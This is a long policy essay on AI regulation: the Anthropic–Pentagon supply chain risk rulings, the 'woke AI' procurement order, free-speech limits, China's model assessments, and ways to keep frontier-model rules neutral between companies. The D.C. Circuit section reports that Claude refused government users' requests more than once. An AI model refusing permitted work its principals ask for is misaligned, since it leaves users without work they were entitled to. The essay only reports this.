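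Anthropic received two formal designations on 4 March. One was under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Defense Secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. The other was under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security across federal procurement. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in San Francisco, where Lin sits.

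### Judge Lin's ruling

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing even if the company had not spoken.

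Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic had met this test. Much of her evidence about motive came from the government's own documents. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

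The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the department completed the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought that nobody would write this to a suspected saboteur. The email is good evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that it was punishing speech. Hegseth may have wanted to use the designation as leverage to get the contract clause, which would be an abuse of the statute but not retaliation for anything Anthropic had said.

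Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government dropped this claim once Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model after delivery. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could do that, and that the department tests each new model before using it.

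Hegseth also failed to follow the required procedure. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

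Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it heard Anthropic's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supplies during a war. The Department of War reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

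On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The main question was the meaning of section 4713, which covers the risk that a person will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent, like the words before it. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

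According to the majority, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Claude had more than once refused government users' requests, and Anthropic and the department had argued over its use in a military operation overseas. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably fear similar problems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals and that the danger from future updates was theoretical.

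The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the two. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

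Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" (Law&Crime).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full-court rehearings are rare, although the law firm thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. The request was still pending in November, and the designation stands in the meantime, so contractors may not use Claude in their Defense Department work. National Law Review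 advises them to treat the ban as fully in force despite Anthropic's win in California.

### Why the wording of the statutes mattered

The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two different laws. Section 3252 contains the word "adversary", so a court has to ask whether the supplier is hostile. The D.C. Circuit found nothing in section 4713 that requires this, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in Lin's case.

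On free speech the rulings do conflict, since one court found retaliation and the other found none in the same events. The difference between the statutes probably explains part of this also. Under section 3252 the government had to claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage. It had no evidence for this, so Lin looked for the real reason and found it in the officials' own words. Under section 4713 the government only had to say that Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from doing something the department wanted, which was true and which Anthropic had said openly.

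A judge who already has a plausible lawful reason for a decision has less cause to look for an unlawful one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing Katsas suggested setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric", because the department would still be worried about an unpredictable model.

Nearly every AI company restricts its models, so under the majority's reading an official who dislikes a company would usually have a lawful ground for acting against it. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off an agency for not paying its bills would also count as a risk. An AI company targeted this way could still try to prove retaliation, most easily by showing that the government tolerated the same restriction from a competitor.

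Copying the word "adversary" into a law on frontier models would not work, because a model that helps people make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer means well. A safety law has to look at what the model does, much as section 4713 does, so protection against officials with bad motives has to come from other provisions, such as a short list of risks and an explicit ban on considering the developer's speech.

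### The order against "woke AI"

The Pentagon dispute was about a company's terms and public statements, but the government had already started to regulate models' output, at least in the versions it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, and a chatbot's answer that users should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

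The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and indicates when an answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a developer breaks these principles and does not fix the problem, the developer must pay for removing the model.

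The White House budget office put the order into effect with a December 2025 memorandum that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum relies mostly on paperwork and does not require a government examiner to score a model's political leanings before an agency buys it. A developer supplies its acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights.

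This probably reflects how hard neutrality is to measure. Anthropic published one method in November 2025. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and another model judges whether it helped equally with both. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead asked about 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models. On most of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant.

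The two methods measure different things, and neither shows whether an answer is true. The order's principles can also conflict. An accurate answer about who won the 2020 election will seem partisan to some users, and the order does not specify which principle should then take priority.

Supporters see the order as an ordinary condition of purchase. They argue that a government paying for a research tool can insist on accurate answers, and that private customers can still buy whatever they like. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called the order light-touch because a developer can largely comply by disclosing how it steers its model. Critics such as Senator Edward Markey reply that the order uses federal money to press private companies towards one political viewpoint. The order names DEI as its example of dogma and gives no example from the right,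 which encourages officials to look for bias in one direction.

The critics' worry depends partly on whether developers make a separate model for the government. Claude Gov shows that they can. But if a developer sells everyone the same model, any change it makes to satisfy a federal buyer would also affect the public.

### What the First Amendment allows

American courts treat a rule as content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on posters criticising the mayor is content-based, and courts almost always strike such rules down. A limit on the volume of loudspeakers is content-neutral, because it applies whatever the speaker says. Courts uphold a content-neutral rule if it serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than it needs to.

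Officials can also restrict speech without making a rule, by pressuring the businesses a speaker depends on. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Lin cited the case to counter the Pentagon's claim that a dispute over business relationships has nothing to do with speech. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic applied similar pressure. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was personally immune from the NRA's claim for damages, so a company may win on the First Amendment question and still receive no money.

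If a law requiring approval for frontier models were challenged on free-speech grounds, the government would probably argue first that a model is a product, not speech. Courts have not settled this question. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Appeals courts have long treated computer code as speech but allowed regulation of what the code does when it runs. Under this approach, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network has a good chance of surviving, because it concerns a capability and not a message.

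Licensing also faces the objection that it is a prior restraint, a power to stop speech before it reaches anyone. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law because it lacked safeguards such as a short deadline and a prompt decision by a judge. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) it struck down a law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks on almost any ground. The Court did not require proof that he had abused this power, because the lack of standards was enough to invalidate the law. If courts regard releasing a model as speech, a law that let an agency block models posing undefined "unacceptable" risks would have the same defect. So would a legal standard based on Lutnick's remark about "alignment" with US interests.

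A law confined to Amodei's four risks looks much safer, and one that let the agency consider misinformation or political bias would probably fail. But if a hostile official applied even a well-drafted law selectively, the targeted company would have to try to prove a motive, as Anthropic did.

### China's registration of generative AI

China, Loesel's example of a registry that became a licensing system, considers political content when it approves AI services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity. A service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm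 with the authorities.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from the national standards committee, sets out what an assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics.

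The same document covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, which regulators in democracies also worry about. Chinese officials present everything on the list as a security matter. Using the word "safety" in a statute therefore does little to keep political tests out of it, and an American law could acquire one if a single item were added to its list of risks.

The "woke AI" order is much less restrictive than the Chinese system. It covers only government purchases, developers can meet most of it through disclosure, and courts can review how officials use it. But as in China, officials define acceptable political content and attach a commercial consequence to it. That consequence would be far greater if Congress or an agency wrote the order's neutrality principle into binding rules on the release of models.

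### Keeping lawful expression out of a safety power

A safety law can avoid this pressure by giving the regulator no authority over lawful expression. It would list the dangerous capabilities that officials may test for, and forbid them to delay or restrict a model because of the viewpoints in its answers or its developer's public statements. It could also require officials to record every change they request to a model's behaviour, so that a court could check whether any request went beyond the list. Some cases would still be hard to decide, however the law was worded.

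A rule against models that supply dangerous technical instructions, such as a recipe for nerve agent, looks content-based because the instructions consist of words. American courts have sometimes allowed restrictions like this. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A regulator should therefore ask how much a model adds to what a determined person can already find, and how many people the result could kill. A ban on whole subjects, such as toxicology, would block textbook material along with weapons instructions.

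*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made models considerably more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government could reasonably worry about a foreign intelligence service using such a model. But persuasive ability is hard to regulate, because good campaign speeches also change people's minds about politics, and an agency that measured this ability would have to decide how much political influence is too much.

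None of Amodei's four risks covers persuasion, and it is probably right to leave it out of any power to block models. Otherwise an administration could decide, shortly before an election, which models are too convincing to release. Legislators can still act against fraud, impersonation and undisclosed bots, because a court can establish those without judging the political message. This leaves a gap, since a persuasive model might do serious harm without deceiving anyone about who is speaking.

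## What makes a rule neutral between companies

A safety law that keeps officials away from lawful speech can still let them favour one developer over another. An official whose only job is to measure hacking ability could finish a friendly company's review in a week and a critic's in three months. Legal scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly in fields such as banking and policing. Their work suggests six tests that anyone can apply to a bill on frontier models:

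1. The rule describes conduct or capabilities and does not pick out companies. Otherwise legislators could write a law to hurt one developer.
2. The government publishes the rule before applying it. Otherwise officials can invent a requirement once they know whose model it will catch.
3. Models with similar capabilities go through the same tests on the same timetable. Otherwise officials can punish a company by delaying it and never have to refuse it anything.
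4. Officials give written reasons for each decision, which makes it harder to pass off a political demand as a technical one.
5. Somebody independent can review the decision and overturn it. Without review, officials can ignore the other requirements at no cost.
6. The people who decide have nothing to gain or lose from the result. This stops a rival, or an official who has invested in one, from judging a competitor's model.

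### Where the tests come from

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used a story about a king called Rex to explain why rules should be general and public. Rex first decides every dispute himself, and his subjects can find no pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. His later codes are unclear, contradictory, impossible to obey or always changing, and when he produces a good one, his judgments ignore it. Fuller concluded that laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials should apply them as written. The White House's unpublished review framework resembles Rex's secret code, except that a few large companies have seen it.

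The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* distinguishes formal principles, such as Fuller's, from procedural ones, which concern how officials reach decisions. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American law professor, contributed most to the procedural tests. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that governments should remove unnecessary discretion and confine, structure and check the rest. Rules confine discretion by limiting the choices open to an official. Officials structure it by acting openly, giving written reasons and respecting precedent, and somebody else checks it through supervision or review.

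Davis's *Administrative Procedure in the Regulation of Banking* examines a system close to AI licensing, the chartering of national banks in the United States. Nobody could open a national bank without a charter from the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official. When Davis described the system in late 1966, an examiner investigated each application and wrote a report that the applicant could not see. The Comptroller often refused applications without giving reasons and published almost nothing about the policies behind these decisions. Giving reasons would have taken little extra work, because the files often contained staff memos that explained the decision. The Comptroller began giving reasons that year, after seeing a draft of the article.

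Officials asked Davis what they should do if they suspected a banker of a shady deal but couldn't prove it. He accepted that requiring evidence for every refusal would sometimes harm the public, as happens when a court cannot convict a guilty person. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty whenever its evidence came from a secret intelligence source. Davis would let officials keep sensitive material from the public but require them to put any damaging claim privately to the person it concerned and hear the reply. Such a rule could have helped Anthropic, which complained of receiving only verbal evidence about Fable 5.

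A dispute in Madison, Wisconsin, in the spring of 1969 shows why officials should treat like cases alike. The law professor Frank Remington recounts it in a review of *Discretionary Justice*. Police redirected traffic around a student dance on one street, then tried to stop a dance on another because a city ordinance forbade it. A three-day riot followed. The police explained that they had been short of officers on the first occasion, but students knew that the city closed streets in richer areas for block parties. Remington suspects that the way the police made the decision angered most students more than the ban itself.

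American courts have enforced the rule against decision-makers with a stake in the result, including a commercial stake. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a professional association had filed charges of unprofessional conduct against optometrists who worked for a chain. Alabama's optometry board, whose members were all independent optometrists, was due to hear the charges. The Supreme Court agreed that the board could not fairly hear the case, because its members might gain the chain's customers. An AI review panel staffed by the leading developers would have the same problem.

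The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), in another review of Davis's book, complained that Davis offered no evidence that his measures reduce injustice. Reiss guessed that openness is the most important of these measures and the easiest to subvert, because officials can hold a public hearing and settle the matter in private.

### When legislators single out a company

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. This ban gives an AI company some protection against a law aimed at it, but not a guarantee. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court used the ban to strike down a law that barred Communists from serving as union officers. According to the Heritage Foundation's commentary on the Constitution, the Court rejected the idea that punishment must be retribution for the past. Legislators who want to hurt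 a developer will nearly always claim to be preventing future harm, but after *Brown* that claim is not a complete defence.

In practice, the ban on bills of attainder gives companies little protection. A law may burden one company, even by name, as long as the burden is not a punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder*, courts decide this by asking whether legislatures have traditionally used that burden as a punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. The report counts only five successful claims in the Supreme Court's history. According to Justia's *Bills of Attainder and Ex Post Facto Laws*, a law about Richard Nixon's presidential papers survived although it applied only to him, because he was "a legitimate class of one".

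Two technology companies have argued that laws aimed at them were bills of attainder, or legislative punishments, and both lost. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products of the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab. Judge David Tatel (2018), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Kaspersky's challenge. Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2024) rejected the same argument against the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. His opinion compared that law to a "line-of-business restriction", which keeps a company out of a particular trade (quoted in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on bills of attainder protects companies.

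The ban on bills of attainder is also directed at legislatures, whereas the actions against Anthropic came from cabinet secretaries. An essay listed on Just Security's *Bill of Attainder* page argues that the ban invalidates those actions anyway, but Anthropic won its main victory on other grounds.

Congress is therefore fairly free to single out a developer if it can give a plausible security reason. The bill doesn't need to name the developer. A bill covering "any company that has sued the Defense Department over an AI contract" would look general but probably apply only to Anthropic. Readers can detect this by asking whether the bill would treat the same model differently if another company had built it, which a neutral bill would not do.

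### Why fast-moving technology produces vague laws

A law that describes capabilities can still leave officials to decide what the description means. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a law a rule if its content is settled before people act, and a standard if its content is settled afterwards, when an official or judge applies it. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what it forbids only when a judge decides the case.

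A rule such as a speed limit takes more work to write than a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", because somebody has to work out the right limit in advance. It is easier to apply, though, since drivers, police and judges don't have to work out what it means each time. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better where the same situation comes up often, as it does on a motorway. Situations seldom repeat in frontier AI, where perhaps a dozen companies each release a few models a year and each model differs from the last. If time and money were the only concerns, legislators might well be right to choose standards.

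Rapid progress in AI also pushes legislators toward broad wording. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to beat Britain's Zero Energy network, which testers had spent months building. If a statute had named this exercise as the test for dangerous hacking ability, the results would soon have been of little use to officials in judging which of the strongest models was more dangerous. Legislators who expect tests to become outdated this way write "unacceptable risk" instead and leave the details to an agency.

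Kaplow mainly compares rules and standards by the cost of information. The comparison changes if the official may be biased, because under a standard the official decides what speed is excessive after seeing who was driving.

Strict rules can also widen officials' discretion if nobody can obey them, and as Davis wrote in a line quoted by Reiss, "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". Remington points out that legislatures deliberately write gambling laws too broadly, so that professional gamblers cannot find a loophole, and expect the police to leave friendly card games alone. Under a rule against releasing any model that somebody can jailbreak, all developers would probably be breaking the law, because none can yet rule out jailbreaks, and officials could choose which to pursue.

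A workable compromise is for Congress to list the dangers in a statute and leave the details to an agency, but require it to publish them before any developer submits a model. This uses the distinction Kaplow (2012) draws in *General Characteristics of Rules* between how detailed a law is and when somebody supplies the detail. For example, the agency could announce each January how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and which kinds of test it will run, and apply these criteria to every model submitted that year. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 1971 that agencies state the standards behind their decisions as far as is feasible. The drawback is that a new danger discovered in February might fall outside the published criteria for most of a year, so the law would need a separate emergency power.

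### Equal wording and unequal burdens

A rule is formally neutral if its text treats companies alike, and effectively neutral if its burdens and the decisions made under it do too. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and reports. This is 40% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 million, but 0.4% for one that brings in $5 billion. The smaller company would probably have to raise money or leave the market, while the larger one would hardly be affected. The law would help the larger company even if nobody who voted for it intended this.

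Delay has a similar effect. During a two-month review, a large developer keeps selling its older models and other products, while a start-up with one model may have nothing to sell.

Legislators can reduce the burden of testing costs on small companies by exempting companies below a certain size or by paying for the tests from public funds. But a small company's model may be just as dangerous as a large company's, and testing it properly costs about as much. An exemption would then protect competition by exposing the public to more risk. Public funding avoids this problem, but taxpayers would cover a cost that developers create.

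A rule can discriminate by business model as well as by size. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it on their own computers. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to switch off its model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply because their models run on servers they control, but an open-weight developer has no way to reach the copies on other people's machines. The rule would effectively ban open-weight frontier models without mentioning them. It would also break Fuller's requirement that people must be able to obey the law, at least for companies that had already published their weights.

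The difference between open-weight and closed developers matters for safety, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Officials who ignored this would favour open-weight developers by holding them to a lower safety standard. Unequal burdens seem fair when they follow from a difference in risk, but not when two equally dangerous models are treated differently because their makers differ in size or sell them differently.

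A better rule would test each model in the form a determined user could obtain. Testers would try to defeat a closed model's safeguards and would test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. An open-weight model that could do little harm without them would pass. Its developer would still face the harder test, but the reason would be how it chose to release the model.

### What officials did with discretion over tariffs

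Trade offers the best evidence of how officials use loose discretion over companies. In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and the tariffs eventually covered about $550 billion of imports a year. Companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office had published criteria, such as whether the product was available outside China, but it decided every application itself, without effective outside oversight.

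Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected all 52,747 applications and kept 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete records. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. They looked up what each company's political action committee, a fund that collects employees' donations for candidates, had given in the 2016 election cycle. They chose this period because the tariffs did not yet exist, so companies could hardly have been donating to escape them. They used probit models, which estimate how much each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant.

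Donations to Republicans, who controlled the executive, raised a company's chance of approval, while donations to Democrats lowered it. For a company with an average chance of 14.6%, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) in Republican donations, relative to the company's size, raised the chance by 3.94 percentage points, to about 18.5%. The same increase in Democratic donations lowered it by 3.40 points, to about 11.2%. The published criteria also affected approval, so the process was only partly political.

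Republican donors may have differed from other applicants in some other way that helped their applications. Fotak and colleagues repeated the analysis with controls for each company's state, industry and number of employees, and the donation effects remained. They also looked at cases where several companies had applied for the same product and received different answers. Their estimate for lobbying, however, lost statistical significance once they controlled for the state. Donors to the ruling party might have done well because their applications were better informed, but that seems unlikely to explain why donors to the opposition did badly.

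This happened even though the criteria and decisions were public, and investors seem to have understood it. When the office approved a company whose donations leaned away from Republicans, the company's shares rose by about 2% over five days, apparently because the approval was a surprise. Approvals for companies whose donations favoured Republicans produced no significant change in share price.

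The researchers also examined exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department handled in the same period. Applications were public there too, but other companies could file objections and the department's inspector general oversaw the process. Among 14,671 requests, neither donations nor lobbying was related to approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security ran this process, and it later restricted Fable 5 with a letter that went through no such procedure.

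This is encouraging for Davis's approach, but the two programmes differed in more than their oversight. The Commerce Department approved nearly 89% of the steel and aluminium requests in the sample, which would have made favouritism harder to detect. Any favouritism may also have taken another form. *Watchdog Finds Tariff Exclusion Process May Unfairly Favor Objectors* (Williams, 2019) reports that the inspector general found evidence of unofficial communications that may have given objecting companies undue influence, the kind of private channel Reiss had warned about. The timetable was also unreliable, since the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department decided requests without objections in about half the time it had published.

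The safeguards did not protect the programme itself either. The department stopped processing requests in February 2025 under two presidential proclamations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Exclusions*.

Fotak and colleagues studied one administration and do not claim that others behaved the same way. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they conclude that federal institutions "do not prevent" an administration from using exemptions like this. That conclusion is more useful to people writing an AI law than the findings about one administration, because they cannot know which administration will apply the law.

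Officials with great power over companies do not always use it politically. The European Commission, which can block large mergers, has long faced accusations of protecting European companies from American ones, especially after it stopped General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001. Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, point out that the accusation rested on a few famous cases and that earlier studies had used samples of 96 to 245 mergers. They examined more than 5,000 mergers reported between 1990 and 2014 and found that the Commission was no more likely to challenge foreign buyers, and if anything slightly less likely.

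The researchers tested only for bias by nationality, so they cannot rule out favours for politically connected companies, and they accept that protectionism may have influenced an occasional case. The Commission's procedure would pass most of the six tests. The Commission works to legal deadlines and publishes reasoned decisions, and companies can appeal to the EU courts, which overturned three of its merger bans in 2002. The study does not show that this procedure made the Commission behave well, but its findings fit with the steel result.

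### Too few companies to show a pattern

Researchers could measure bias in tariff and merger decisions because officials had made thousands of them. There are far fewer decisions about frontier AI. If five developers have equally risky models and officials choose at random which release to hold back, there is a one in five chance that the second hold falls on the same developer as the first. Two holds in a row are therefore only weak evidence of bias. Three in a row would happen by chance 4% of the time, just below the 5% that many scientists accept as significant, but by then the developer has had three releases delayed.

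Subtler bias would take much longer to detect. Suppose political donations changed a developer's chance of approval by as much as Republican donations changed it in the tariff study. By a standard statistical calculation, a researcher would need about 1,400 decisions on favoured companies and 1,400 on the others to have a good chance of detecting the bias. If twelve developers each submitted four models a year, it would take nearly 60 years to accumulate that many decisions.

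Crude bias would show up sooner. If officials held back half of one developer's models and a tenth of everyone else's, 12 to 20 reviews of that developer's models might be enough to reveal it. At four models a year, that would still take three to five years, by which time the president responsible might have left office.

Assuming that all models are equally risky also makes the problem look easier than it is. Even a fair official will hold up the company that first releases a model with a dangerous new ability before holding up its rivals, and may do so again if that company stays ahead. People can therefore dispute whether the government was biased when it treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 differently, since either a fair official or a biased one could have done the same.

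Courts have trouble judging whether the government has singled out a company. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let Grace Olech sue her village because it had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before it would connect her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. A company that says an agency singled it out must also point to others in the same position that the agency treated better. The developer of the most capable model in the world may have no comparable company to point to.

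A developer can check whether officials followed procedure years before anyone could find a pattern in their decisions. It knows on the day a deadline passes whether officials have met it, and it can see whether they ran the published tests and gave their reasons. If the agency also publishes the dates on which each review began and ended, the developer can compare its own wait with its rivals'. A law could make any breach of these duties a ground for appeal without requiring proof of a political motive, so that a court could act while the release was still pending.

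## Deciding which companies and models the rules cover

Favouritism can also enter when legislators decide which companies a law covers, because deadlines, published tests and written reasons protect only those companies. A legislator who wants to spare one developer can set a threshold just above its size. Because so few firms are near the threshold, a small change to it can have the same effect as naming a company in the law.

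### Computing power

Most laws on frontier models start with training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate this from the number of chips and the hours they will run, so it knows before training starts whether the law will apply. The best argument for compute as a protection against favouritism is that an official who dislikes the company cannot change whether the law applies.

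A threshold based on training compute is only a proxy for danger. Many bills set it at 10²⁶ operations, but no research has shown that models above that figure are especially likely to cause a catastrophe, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, chose that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, improved mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and through using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

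By the end of 2026 the gap was much wider. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting reinforcement learning, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). Early in 2025 Anthropic had told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger.

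Better algorithms explain most of the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and generating training data, but a threshold based on single runs excludes it.

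Developers can also influence how much computing power is counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used to generate synthetic training data, repeat part of a training run after a crash, or try a technique that fails. A law has to answer each question, and the developer keeps the records. A compute threshold therefore favours companies with efficient methods, and probably those that rely on distillation from a competitor's stronger model.

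### Revenue, spending and measured capability

Revenue is harder to manipulate, since auditors already check it and few companies would turn away customers to avoid a safety law. But it measures commercial success, so a revenue threshold exempts rich laboratories that have not started selling anything as well as small firms, which fixed compliance costs burden most. It also benefits open-weight developers that give their models away.

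Spending on AI development is a better guide to whether a company could build a dangerous model, but it is easier to disguise. A company can book researchers' salaries under another heading or have a sister company rent its chips. A spending threshold also favours companies that find cheaper methods. If training costs keep falling, it will miss more and more of the companies that could build dangerous models.

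The most direct approach is to measure what a model can do, as the NSA does with its classified threshold for hacking ability. This gives power to whoever chooses the test and the passing score. A developer can also lower its model's score by making only a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. The evaluation group METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Officials would have another chance to favour someone each time they replaced an outdated test.

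Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect, and they see gathering evidence about these properties as a main purpose of regulation. A law that applied only after someone had shown a model to be dangerous would also come too late to serve that purpose.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.) A law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. It could then also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets or watching for sabotage by employees. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and the firms are easier to identify than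 the risky products.

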